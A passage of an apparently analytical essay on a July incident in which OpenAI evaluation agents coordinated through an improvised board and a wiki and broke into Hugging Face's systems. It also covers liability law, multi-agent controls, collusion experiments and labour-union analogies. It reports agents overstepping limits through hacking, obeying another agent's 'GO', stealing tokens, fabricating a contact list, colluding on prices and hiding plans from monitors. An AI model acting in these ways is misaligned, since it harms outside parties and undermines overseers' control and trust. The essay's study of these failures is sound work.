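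It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the site during training, so new agents already knew where to look, and he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny this. But the researchers found the wiki partly by asking Kimi K3, another company's model, to list old forums and wikis where agents might be able to write. DseWiki's software came second among the wikis it named. Kimi presumably never went through OpenAI's training, so agents could have thought of this type of site by reasoning alone. This doesn't explain why they chose that particular wiki, but once a few agents had posted there, others with the same idea could have found their pages.

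### Training with partners

The inclination to look for other agents may have come from training for teamwork. In interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

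Brown's account counts against the idea that agents cooperate simply because they imitate human writing. The earlier models' training data also included text about committees and shared mailboxes, yet those models worked badly together. But Brown attributes the improvement mainly to models becoming more capable in general, so training with partners may be only part of the reason.

In that training, an agent can start a few helpers for its own task and talk to them through an official tool. The July group had over a thousand agents, with separate tasks and no such tool. OpenAI believes that the habit generalised, spreading from the situation in which agents learned it to one that only resembled it. An agent that has often earned rewards by asking a helper when stuck may look for somebody to ask even when it has no helper.

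OpenAI found rare cases of this in earlier training runs. Typically one agent wrote a note as a memory aid or to test a system, and others found it and inferred that they weren't alone. The wiki developed in a similar way, with lists of links in May and direct messages about three weeks later. This pattern fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that had never trained with partners might do the same. OpenAI has little reason to invent an explanation that blames its own training, but the explanation is also fairly comforting because a company can hope to remove a habit through training.

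The agents were also too ready to take instructions from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" in its reasoning and carried on. OpenAI is now developing training to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

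These tendencies vary across agents and setups. Some agents read the July board and declined to take part, one reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also reran the hacking test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The result covers only break-ins, so it doesn't show that the agents would have stopped talking to one another.

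### What "emergent" still covers

Understanding AI writes that the July agents organised themselves "unprompted", but also that OpenAI's models didn't adopt their new habits spontaneously. The two claims are compatible. If OpenAI's account is right, the company trained its models to cooperate, but nobody specified that HOLD should protect a file, that an agent could replace an absent owner's file after a countdown, or that a backup page should start with ZZZ.

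"Emergent" is a fair word for the agents' rules, but an odd one for their ability to work together, which they learned in training. Similarly, a school that teaches its pupils to work in groups might later discover that they have set up a ring for sharing test answers, with a rota and a rule against telling outsiders. The teachers taught the pupils to divide up work, but wrote neither the rota nor the rule. The agents' rules were emergent in the ordinary sense that no person specified them, but not in Flint Ashery and colleagues' strict sense, because every agent on the July board could read what the whole group was posting.

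An overseer who erases a board removes its rules, at least until agents invent new ones, but leaves the disposition in the model. OpenAI erased the May board, and agents on its research model had another running within days. A developer can test for the disposition before any board exists by giving one agent a hard task and an empty shared folder, then checking whether it writes to agents that nobody has mentioned.

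### Five agents and a pool of tokens

*The agents, they just want to talk*, a blog post by snats, describes an attempt to reproduce the July behaviour with five agents running on GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in the attack. Each agent was told to "live as long as possible". It could write only while it had tokens left, but it could claim more from a common pool. It could also read and write files in a shared directory, where it was invited to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates". The agents were told to watch for tasks, but none came.

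In one session, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000. The pool gained another 1,000 after a minute and then every five minutes. The first agent to realise that it could claim tokens raced to take them. Later the agents left one another notes and tried to cooperate.

In another session, the agents had only 2,000 tokens each, with 2,000 in the pool. They had to write in a single shared file and sign every message. Again they quickly emptied the pool. Then they discovered that they could take tokens from one another, which snats had allowed by mistake and never mentioned to them. Agent-1 took 1,750 tokens from agent-3. Agents also used the shared file to plan joint raids on others.

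snats calls this a tragedy of the commons, the situation in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. That isn't quite right. A pasture grows back more slowly if too many sheep graze on it, but in the session with refills the pool gained the same number of tokens however much the agents took. They could only fight over how to divide it. Restraint would have made the division fairer without making the pool last any longer for the group as a whole.

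The study provides little evidence on whether the July organisation was spontaneous. The instructions pointed the agents to a shared directory and suggested that they write in it, so it's no surprise that they did. snats gave the agents no task, believing that the July agents had none, but each July agent had its own task, often an impossible one. The budgets, the agents' names and the form of the messages all changed in the second session, so nobody can tell which change led to the thefts. snats describes only a few sessions, with no comparison to a model that hadn't been trained for cooperation.

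The thefts still contrast with July, when agents shared discoveries and a few risked their own runs for others. An agent keeps a discovery after sharing it but loses any tokens it gives away. If incentives explain much of the agents' cooperation, they should share information more readily than tokens, as these few sessions suggest.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

OpenAI or another developer could settle much of this by training two versions of one model on the same tasks for the same length of time, giving only one version partners and a messaging tool. The developer would then put fifty agents of each version in a sealed copy of the July setting, with some impossible tasks and an empty shared folder that no instruction mentions.

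If only the agents that had trained with partners built a board, the training would be the main cause. If both versions built one equally often, imitation or incentives would be the better explanation. To distinguish imitation from incentives, the developer could repeat the test with tasks so different that no agent could help another. Agents following incentives should then stop posting, while agents imitating an office might keep holding meetings.

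Other groups would find a few old messages in the folder, which would show how much agents pick up from them. OpenAI could also run versions of the July model saved before and after the May board appeared. If only the later versions looked for other agents, that would support its view that the events of May shaped the model. OpenAI has kept the model's files in restricted storage, so it may still be able to run this test.

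The developer would need many groups of each kind, perhaps twenty, because a single early note can start a whole board. Fifty agents that all reply to the same note count as one piece of evidence about whether boards form, and so does the July board, despite its 1,200 agents.

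## Who answers for a group of agents, and which rules could govern one

Whatever made OpenAI's agents work together, Hugging Face's staff had to find the intruders, shut them out and establish what they had taken. Somebody should answer for that, but about 700 agents joined the attack, and many of them may have contributed very little.

When many small contributions add up to a harm that none of them could have caused alone, everyone involved can blame somebody else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials.

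*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small and fairly harmless case. In mid-2025 several agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked the others to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them to stop looking for a list that didn't exist. o3's original mistake would have done little damage without Sonnet's file and the other agents' trust in it.

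### Many hands in the July break-in

The July attack involved more parties, and OpenAI had several of the roles. The table combines OpenAI's disclosures with details from a Register article that SoylentNews reposted.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer | The models' training, including training to cooperate | Staff had noticed an agent using a message board in May |
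| OpenAI, as evaluator | The tasks, the budgets and the safeguards, some of which it switched off | A June alert had led staff to agents using an improvised board |
| OpenAI, as owner of the test network | The server through which the agents got out | Agents had overloaded the server on 4 July |
| JFrog, maker of the server's software | The code whose flaws the agents exploited | Probably nothing, since the flaws were previously unknown |
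| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | An access point where anyone could run code | Not public |
| Hugging Face | The systems that the agents broke into | An AI agent was attacking, but not whose |
| Each agent | Its own run and messages | Often, that the attack was not allowed |

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for what somebody did. By that standard, nearly none of the agents individually caused the harm, because another agent would probably have done the same work. OpenAI's decision to run this test on this network did cause it, because none of the 700 agents would have been there otherwise. The attack might also have failed without JFrog's flaws or the Modal customer's open access point, but neither party had any say over what the agents did.

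Reid and colleagues explain that a harm can be hard to trace to one agent because the records are incomplete or investigators can't tell which step was decisive. Better records help with both problems, but not when many individually reasonable actions combine to cause the harm, because then no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest deciding in advance who is accountable, for example the owner of the system. A company with 700 agents can then assign responsibility without working out which agent contributed most to the harm.

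Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour, rather than the test's design and management's decisions, may help the company defend itself. Their warning matters because a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. But investigators need to study the agents' behaviour too, since it shows which of the company's decisions were dangerous. Without reading the agents' reasoning, for instance, nobody would know how much the impossible tasks contributed to the attack.

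### What American law can reach

It is easier to hold OpenAI morally responsible than legally liable. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test at work, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that person carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't extend to agents, because the employer is liable for a wrong the employee commits, and an AI system isn't a legal person and has no legal duties to violate. The main American law against hacking doesn't help either, because it covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without permission, and Congress wrote it with human intentions in mind.

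The remaining claim is negligence, which would require Hugging Face to show that people at OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Nobody has settled what reasonable care is in this field, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Writing in July, Weil thought it unclear whether relaxing the safeguards was unreasonable, given what the company knew. But OpenAI reported in August that staff had noticed a message board in May, which makes negligence easier to argue. It doesn't prove the case, because a company that knows its agents are leaving one another notes might still not foresee an attack on another firm.

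Legislators could instead extend the employer's rule to AI agents. Weil thinks this would probably make OpenAI liable for the July attack, because the agents were pursuing the score the company had set as their goal. He compares them to a nightclub bouncer who handles a guest too roughly while working the door. The club wouldn't be liable if the bouncer left the door to assault a romantic rival, and a developer would probably not be liable for an agent that pursued an unintended goal of its own, even though people worry most about such agents. Groups make this worse, because greater loyalty among agents might reduce what their owner has to pay. An agent that gave up its own score to help the others was arguably no longer doing the job OpenAI had given it.

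Weil prefers strict liability, the rule that makes keepers of wild animals pay for the harm their animals do, however careful the keepers have been. Under this rule, nobody would need to identify a careless employee or the agent whose action was decisive. But a developer would also have to pay for harm it couldn't reasonably have prevented, and it might respond by running fewer tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would then know less about what their models can do.

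A court may soon have to consider some of these questions. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Hugging Face itself seems unlikely to sue.

### When agents belong to different owners

One company owned all the agents in July. If agents from several companies cause harm together, it may be unclear which company's agent was responsible.

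Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a form with the entries "coffee", "03-07-2026" and "18". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent has used the form correctly by its own firm's standards, so neither firm's records will show a mistake. The firms can prevent this by agreeing beforehand what the entries mean and who will settle disputes.

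Such an agreement doesn't help when the owners profit and outsiders bear the cost. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from Germany, where margins at petrol stations with one or two competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software. Hammond and colleagues use the same market as a case study in collusion. The programs weren't language models and had no channel for exchanging messages. Each may have learned separately that cutting prices only made its rivals cut theirs. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement, but in that case every owner could truthfully say it had never made one with anybody.

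The essay in Social Europe compares this kind of harm to a financial crisis, in which reasonable decisions by solvent banks can combine into a disaster that nobody intended. It recommends supervising the system as well as its parts, as financial regulators do. But those regulators license banks and can demand their records, while no authority has a list of the agents now at work.

### What the EU AI Act covers

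The European Union's AI Act places many of its duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. For the most powerful general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the large-scale risks it poses, protect it from cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, also have a reporting duty under the Act.

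It is doubtful whether these duties covered the July attack. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a regulator could argue that it stopped applying once the agents reached the internet.

No article of the Act sets out rules for groups of interacting agents. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest. It says that providers assessing a model's risks should consider, among other things, whether the model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. But each provider only has to consider its own model. If two companies' models misbehave only when they interact, neither company has clearly failed in its duty.

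### The case for compulsory disclosure

The law was clearer about the duties of the victim, Hugging Face. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that under British and European data-protection law, a company must report a breach of personal data in the same circumstances whether a person or an AI agent caused it. Hugging Face may therefore have had to report the attack even if OpenAI did not.

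Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell whose agents were behind them. OpenAI identified itself five days later, and says it learned of the attack only after the announcement. By then Hugging Face had contained the breach on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

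An earlier warning would have been more useful. By the end of June, OpenAI staff had seen agents use a board inside the company's network, and somebody there had apparently found the agents' pages on the German wiki. The company published none of this, so Hugging Face had no particular reason to watch for agents that worked together. A duty to report serious harm wouldn't have changed that, because the wiki posts did little damage. The law would also have to cover near misses, for example by requiring a report whenever agents build a communication channel that nobody gave them.

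Companies are unlikely to publish their AI failures voluntarily. Reid and colleagues find that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that were already public, while subtler failures that companies discover internally go unreported. A company that publishes its failures looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, although every company would benefit from reading about the others' failures. A legal duty would solve this collective action problem by requiring every company to publish.

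Compulsory disclosure has drawbacks. A report could show attackers how to exploit a flaw before anyone has fixed it, though companies could report confidentially at first and publish later. Agents share files all the time, so a loose definition of a near miss would send regulators too many trivial reports. A company that never looked for hidden channels would have none to report. To avoid rewarding companies for not looking, the law would also have to require them to monitor their agents, which is a much heavier burden.

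### Could the group itself be responsible?

If no member of a group seems responsible, perhaps the group itself is responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this idea for human organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, a group is an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. They don't suppose that the group has a mind separate from its members, but depending on how it makes decisions, it can do something that most of them oppose.

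Suppose three AI agents are considering whether to email a researcher to ask for a dataset. They have agreed to send the email only if they need the data and the email is honest.

| | Do we need the data? | Is the email honest? | Should we send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the two conditions, both pass, and the group sends an email that two of its three members think it shouldn't send. Those two can say they were against it, and agent 1 can say it had only one vote. List and Pettit conclude that the group should answer for such a decision, along with any members who are at fault, because otherwise people could escape responsibility by acting through groups. A group can be responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls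 which one it takes.

The July board hardly meets these conditions, because it had no settled way of reaching a common judgement. It dropped one plan after a single veto and treated 40 seconds of silence as approval of another. The Claude town in Emergence World is a better candidate, because its residents voted by a fixed procedure and the software carried out some of their decisions.

Even a group that met all the conditions wouldn't automatically have legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and appear in court. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, and critics warned that it would let manufacturers avoid liability.

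The best argument for legal personhood is that a victim could sue the group without first finding out which agent or owner had done what. This would help most when the agents had many owners. But unlike a company, the July board had no assets or directors, and a victim who won a case against such a group would collect nothing. The law could make owners pay into a compensation fund without making the group a legal person. List and Pettit's reasoning also counts against personhood here. They want to hold groups responsible so that people can't use them to avoid responsibility, but making a group of AI agents a legal person would give owners a new way to do so.

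### Controls for one owner, several owners or none

Deciding who pays after an attack only partly helps to prevent the next one. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote a study for the Australian government in August 2026 to help organisations control groups of agents, though it isn't government policy. They sort the failures and controls by who has authority over the agents. The table lists some of them.

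| Who has authority | What can go wrong | Controls | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Errors spread between agents; agents take one another's requests as authorised; helpers keep running after their supervisor stops | Standard forms for messages; a new permission check before each important action; a shutdown that reaches every helper | Realistic tests of whole groups |
| Several organisations, under an agreement | Firms read the same terms differently; agents collude or exhaust a shared resource | Common definitions; joint tests; quotas; monitoring across firms | Places to test rival firms' agents together; incompatible standards |
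| Nobody | One agent poses as many; agents copy themselves and avoid shutdown; people can no longer read their messages | IDs that link agents to their owners; signed tools; strict limits on what one's own agents may do | A trusted issuer of IDs; a way to halt a failure across platforms |

Human organisations have long used many of these controls, such as requiring one person to approve what another proposes. Agents need them more because they obey one another too readily, as the July agent did when it took another's "GO" as authorisation. A new permission check would have tested whether a person had authorised the action.

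Reid and colleagues also want organisations to test human reviewers by slipping known errors into the work they check and measuring how many they catch. Reviewers should have the power to stop agents and a limit on how much they have to read. These precautions are sensible but don't guarantee good judgement. OpenAI's staff, for example, looked into the June alert and still let the evaluation continue.

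The July attack also shows a weakness in how Reid and colleagues sort the failures. They discuss agents leaving their intended environment only under cases that involve several organisations, and groups developing abilities or goals of their own only under cases where nobody is in charge. OpenAI's agents left their environment, and arguably developed such abilities, while one company had authority over all of them. An organisation in the same position that read only the part about single organisations would miss both dangers.

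Reid and colleagues acknowledge that human approval makes a system slower and harder to expand, and that narrow permissions make agents less useful. An agent that can only fill in forms is easy to supervise, but it does little more than ordinary software could.

### Governing the shared environment

Most of these controls work on one organisation's agents. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that people should put as much effort into the environment that agents share as into these controls. They imagine a hundred fishing boats whose crews hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. More captains may ignore the next warning, because the ten who ignored this one were better off. Bariach and Law think that agents will face the same temptation, with no harbourmaster or fines to deter them and no reputation to lose.

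They still want developers to make each model behave well, but they argue that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, and that any open environment will contain some badly behaved agents. The petrol station example supports the first claim, at least if nobody had programmed the software to keep prices high.

Rules for a shared environment are hard to design because groups fail in opposite ways. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, when agents with the same goal get in one another's way, from conflict, when their goals clash, and collusion, when they cooperate in ways that harm others. Conventions that prevent miscoordination can make collusion more effective. On the July board, holds and signatures kept agents from ruining one another's work, which included the attack on Hugging Face.

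But the fishing story doesn't describe the events of July very well. OpenAI owned all the agents and had the authority to make and enforce rules for its network, but it didn't notice in time that the agents were breaking them. That is a good argument for monitoring the environment agents work in, but it isn't evidence that no one has authority over them.

### Written rules and enforced rules in a simulated market

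Institutions are useful as a safeguard partly because they don't depend on knowing an agent's goals, which developers can't reliably check. An outside authority can watch what the agent does and make bad behaviour unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms, each run by an agent.

The firms sold the same two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total quantity rose. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, so they could still collude by each leaving one product to the other firm.

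The researchers were replicating an earlier experiment, whose figures show why this is tempting. The price of each product was

$$P = 100 - \tfrac{Q}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the total quantity. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was a different one for each firm. If each firm does the best it can given what the other makes, the price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

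Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rule, and the second added a written ban on collusion to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program checked the quantities for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn back good standing, and the rules were fixed and public from the start.

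A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the probability of punishment, $S$ is what the punishment costs and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion. With the figures above, collusion adds about 356 a round. A 35% fine costs a colluding firm 630, so it is enough only if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, 20% of rounds would be enough.

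Each condition had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and against one another.

| | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

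With the written rule, the number of runs with severe collusion fell from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance. The rule seems to have helped with Grok, whose average level fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the average for every model and every pairing. The threat alone was rarely enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only 9 of the 90 runs passed without any action. The agents also received a notice about their standing each round, so frequent reminders may explain part of the improvement.

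The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to penalties, but much weaker evidence that customers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, and the program used much the same measures to decide whom to fine. But firms can specialise without charging more. In the earlier experiment, they often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with their cheaper product, the run would count as severe collusion even though the price is 57.5, below the 63 under ordinary competition.

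The markets also had only two firms, and agents that could talk to one another might collude in ways the program wouldn't detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just within fixed limits.

Enforcement from outside avoids the problem in Bin Tareaf's experiment, where letting agents punish one another sometimes backfired. Fines worked here because the researchers had told the agents to maximise profit, but a fine doesn't make an agent accountable. An agent can't compensate a customer or explain its actions to a court, so its owner still has to.

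### The cooperation that rules would cost

Banning all communication between agents would be the simplest way to prevent another July board, but it would also remove much of what makes groups of agents useful. Anthropic's bug-hunting agents shared a forum, and Dochkina's teams did best when agents could read one another's finished work. Limiting agents to standard forms is a milder restriction, but they then can't pass on anything the forms have no box for.

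Fines for specialising could do similar damage. If each of the two firms in the simulated market made 100 units of the product it could make more cheaply and none of the other, the price would fall to 50 and neither firm would waste money making the product that cost it more. But the program would classify this as dividing the market.

Reid and colleagues warn that if developers train agents against what monitors detect, the agents may learn to hide their plans, perhaps in coded messages. They recommend keeping monitors' findings out of training. This means that a developer who catches agents planning something harmful shouldn't simply train them until the plans are no longer visible.

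A company could also give its agents an official channel, record everything in it and let staff close it at any time. Agents could continue to cooperate honestly there, and those that only needed help with their work would have little reason to build their own channel. An official channel would probably not have been enough for the July agents, many of which were looking for a way to cheat.

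## How far the comparison with labour unions and other human groups holds

Employers gave human workers official channels for complaints long before anyone proposed them for AI agents. In the 1920s many American companies set up staff committees for this purpose, partly to keep independent unions out. Congress banned employer-controlled committees of this kind in 1935, reasoning that workers can't bargain through a body their employer runs.

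A labour union has members whose interests differ from their employer's, the power to withhold work, representatives, a counterpart that can grant its demands, and legal protection. The Hollywood writers had all five when they went on strike in 2023. They wanted to protect their pay and credits from AI, among other things, and stopped work for 148 days. The Writers Guild negotiated for them with the studios' association, and federal law barred the studios from firing them for striking. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the resulting agreement says that AI-generated text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay, and that studios can't require writers to use AI.

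### Agents measured against a union

Separate interests are the hardest element to establish. The interests of the July agents and OpenAI differed in a sense, because the agents were trying to get a passing score and OpenAI wanted an honest measurement. But OpenAI had given the agents their goal, and nothing shows that they wanted anything beyond the test. A human writer has to pay her rent whether or not a studio hires her. An agent would have a comparable interest if it sought the same thing under many different instructions and accepted a lower score to get it. The agents in the experiment on tedious work expressed opinions about the system, but they gave up nothing to do so.

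Agents also have little power to withhold work. An agent can refuse a task, but a company can start another copy with different instructions or switch to a competitor's model. A strike would hurt only a company that depended on one model whose copies all refused together. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) cites the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff, who argued that unions use their monopoly power to raise wages and also give workers a voice, meaning a way to get complaints addressed without quitting. Agents can't quit, so a voice is the most they could gain.

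Dean, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about people in *These Parchment Barriers*. Dean argues that rulers have always had to bargain with their populations because they needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation may end this need. If bargaining power comes from being needed, agents that a company can replace in seconds have hardly any. The July agents didn't try to use what little they had, since they withheld nothing and did far more work than anyone wanted.

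No group of agents in these cases is known to have sent a representative to an employer. The July coordinators assigned tasks to other agents but never spoke for them to OpenAI, and the United Agentic Workers' charter names nobody who could speak for its members. OpenAI could have filled the employer's role for the July agents, since it could have removed the impossible tasks, but no agent asked it to.

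It is also unclear who a deal would bind. Suppose a company promises a group of agents that it will explain every rejected piece of work, and the group promises to stop complaining. The group's promise might bind the model, these particular runs of it, or the character that the model plays. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, finds that none of these easily settles who the AI party to a deal is. He proposes treating a group of agents that act together as an organisation, as people do with companies and social movements. This works better for groups that last. The July group lost all its chief coordinators in one night, so an agreement with them would have been of little use the next morning.

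### Employees, joint action and company unions

The ban of 1935 is part of the National Labor Relations Act, which also protects "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". Workers don't need a union to claim this protection. On a freezing day in 1959, seven machinists in Baltimore who had no union walked out of an unheated workshop together, and their employer fired them. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act had protected the walkout. If forty agents stopped work until their manager explained why it kept rejecting their summaries, they would be doing much the same thing.

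But the Act protects only employees, and it defines the term only as including "any employee", with some exceptions. In 1995 the Supreme Court drew on a dictionary that defined an employee as a person who works for another in return for financial or other compensation. An AI agent isn't a person in law, and nobody compensates it. Even if Congress added agents to the definition, the exception for supervisors would probably exclude some of them, such as a coordinator that uses its own judgement to assign work for a company.

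US labour law wouldn't have protected the July attack even if human employees had carried it out. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of strikers who had seized their employer's factory, because the right to strike didn't include a right to break the law.

The rule against company unions is more useful for thinking about agents. It forbids an employer to "dominate or interfere with" a labour organisation or to contribute financial support to it. In 1989 Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer, responded to staff complaints by setting up "action committees" of workers and managers to discuss matters such as pay and absenteeism. The company chose each committee's topics and paid members for their time. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that the company had unlawfully dominated the committees.

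Suppose a developer sets up a council of ten copies of its model to comment on how the company treats its agents. The developer writes the members' instructions, supplies their computing power and can end the council at any time. The Act wouldn't forbid this, since the members aren't employees, but the developer would plainly control the council by the standard applied to Electromation. Besides limiting what the members could discuss, the developer could influence what they wanted through training, which no employer in the 1920s could do with its staff.

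The council's approval would therefore be poor evidence that agents had consented to anything. A unanimous vote for the company's plan might only show that the company had trained an agreeable model, which may also be why agents in Emergence World's Claude town hardly ever voted against a proposal. An objection would deserve more attention, unless the developer had trained or told its agents to object. An outside body could make the council somewhat more independent by writing its instructions and publishing its complaints, but the agents would not have chosen that body either.

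Not every council of agents would be a company union. In 2001 the Board allowed employee committees at a can factory because the committees could make decisions themselves, and so exercised management's authority instead of dealing with management. A council that decides which software faults to fix first is likewise helping to run the company. The problem of control arises only when a council brings agents' complaints to the developer.

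### Why a self-interested agent should refuse

Even people with a common interest often fail to act on it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone benefits from a result whether or not they helped, each person does best by leaving the work to others.

Suppose 100 agents are stuck on their tasks, and one of them could run an experiment that would end its own run. It has a 2% chance of passing if it carries on. The experiment would raise the chance of each of the other 99 by one percentage point. Those 99 agents would together gain 0.99 expected successes, and the group as a whole would gain

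$$99 \times 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.97$$

The volunteer would get none of this and would lose its 2% chance, so an agent that cares only about its own score refuses. If all 100 agents are in the same position, each refuses and nobody runs the experiment.

Unions deal with this through what Olson called selective incentives, such as insurance for members and compulsory membership, which reward only those who contribute or penalise those who don't. A group of agents would find this harder because it can't reward a volunteer whose run has ended. It would have to give the volunteer something worth more than two percentage points beforehand, and the volunteer could then refuse to run the experiment.

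Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found no sign that the July agents tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Agents often joined a project without much thought about whether it would help with their own tasks. Olson's theory can explain some of this, since sharing a discovery took little effort. It can't explain why agents prepared programs that would report on the scorer after the agents' own runs had ended. One of these agents reasoned that it wouldn't see the result itself and that the act would be "altruistic".

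At least one agent was less generous and considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the records it wanted, "to avoid swarm and service patch". It apparently feared that if hundreds of agents used the method at once, somebody would notice and patch the service. An agent has a selfish reason to keep a discovery secret when other agents can use it up, but most discoveries on the board couldn't be used up.

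### Copies of one model

That nearly all the July agents ran on one model gives another possible reason to contribute. Suppose the 100 agents have to adopt a rule before they know which of them will be asked to run the experiment. If the rule is that the chosen agent always agrees, each agent has one chance in 100 of losing two percentage points and 99 chances in 100 of gaining one. Its expected gain, in percentage points, is

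$$\tfrac{99}{100} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{100} \times 2 = 0.97$$

Every agent should therefore want the rule, even though the one eventually chosen would do better by breaking it. People use contracts and penalties to hold one another to such rules. Copies of one model might not need them, because if the chosen agent refuses, its copies would probably refuse too if they were chosen, and such a group never gets the benefit. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

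This explanation of July has two problems. First, an agent that has already been chosen knows its position, so the average over all 100 positions should matter to it only if it is committed to the rule or cares about the others. Second, copies of a model don't always choose alike. Agent 49903 refused to risk its run while others agreed, though it also had better prospects. The published reasoning mentions peers, fairness and obeying the collective, but contains no argument that one copy's choice reveals what the rest would do.

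A simpler possible explanation is that training made the agents helpful to any agent that asked. Researchers could test this by asking agents to volunteer for the same sacrifice, telling some that it would benefit copies of themselves and others that it would benefit a competitor's model. General helpfulness would be the better explanation if agents volunteered equally often for both, whereas volunteering only for copies would suggest that being copies matters.

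### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often avoid the failures Olson described. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries, and found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The July agents had common resources too, including shared files and the server that carried their messages.

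| Ostrom's principle | On the July board |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | None; any agent that found the board could post under any name |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes; HOLD and ownership addressed a real problem, agents overwriting files |
| Users can help to change the rules | Yes, although one proposal allowed only 40 seconds for a veto |
| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Partly; agents noticed broken holds and corrected false reports |
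| Penalties that start small and rise | None, only complaints |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Only the veto, which no agent had to obey |
| Authorities accept the users' right to make rules | No |
| Smaller groups organised within larger ones | Partly; there were teams and lanes, but no settled levels |

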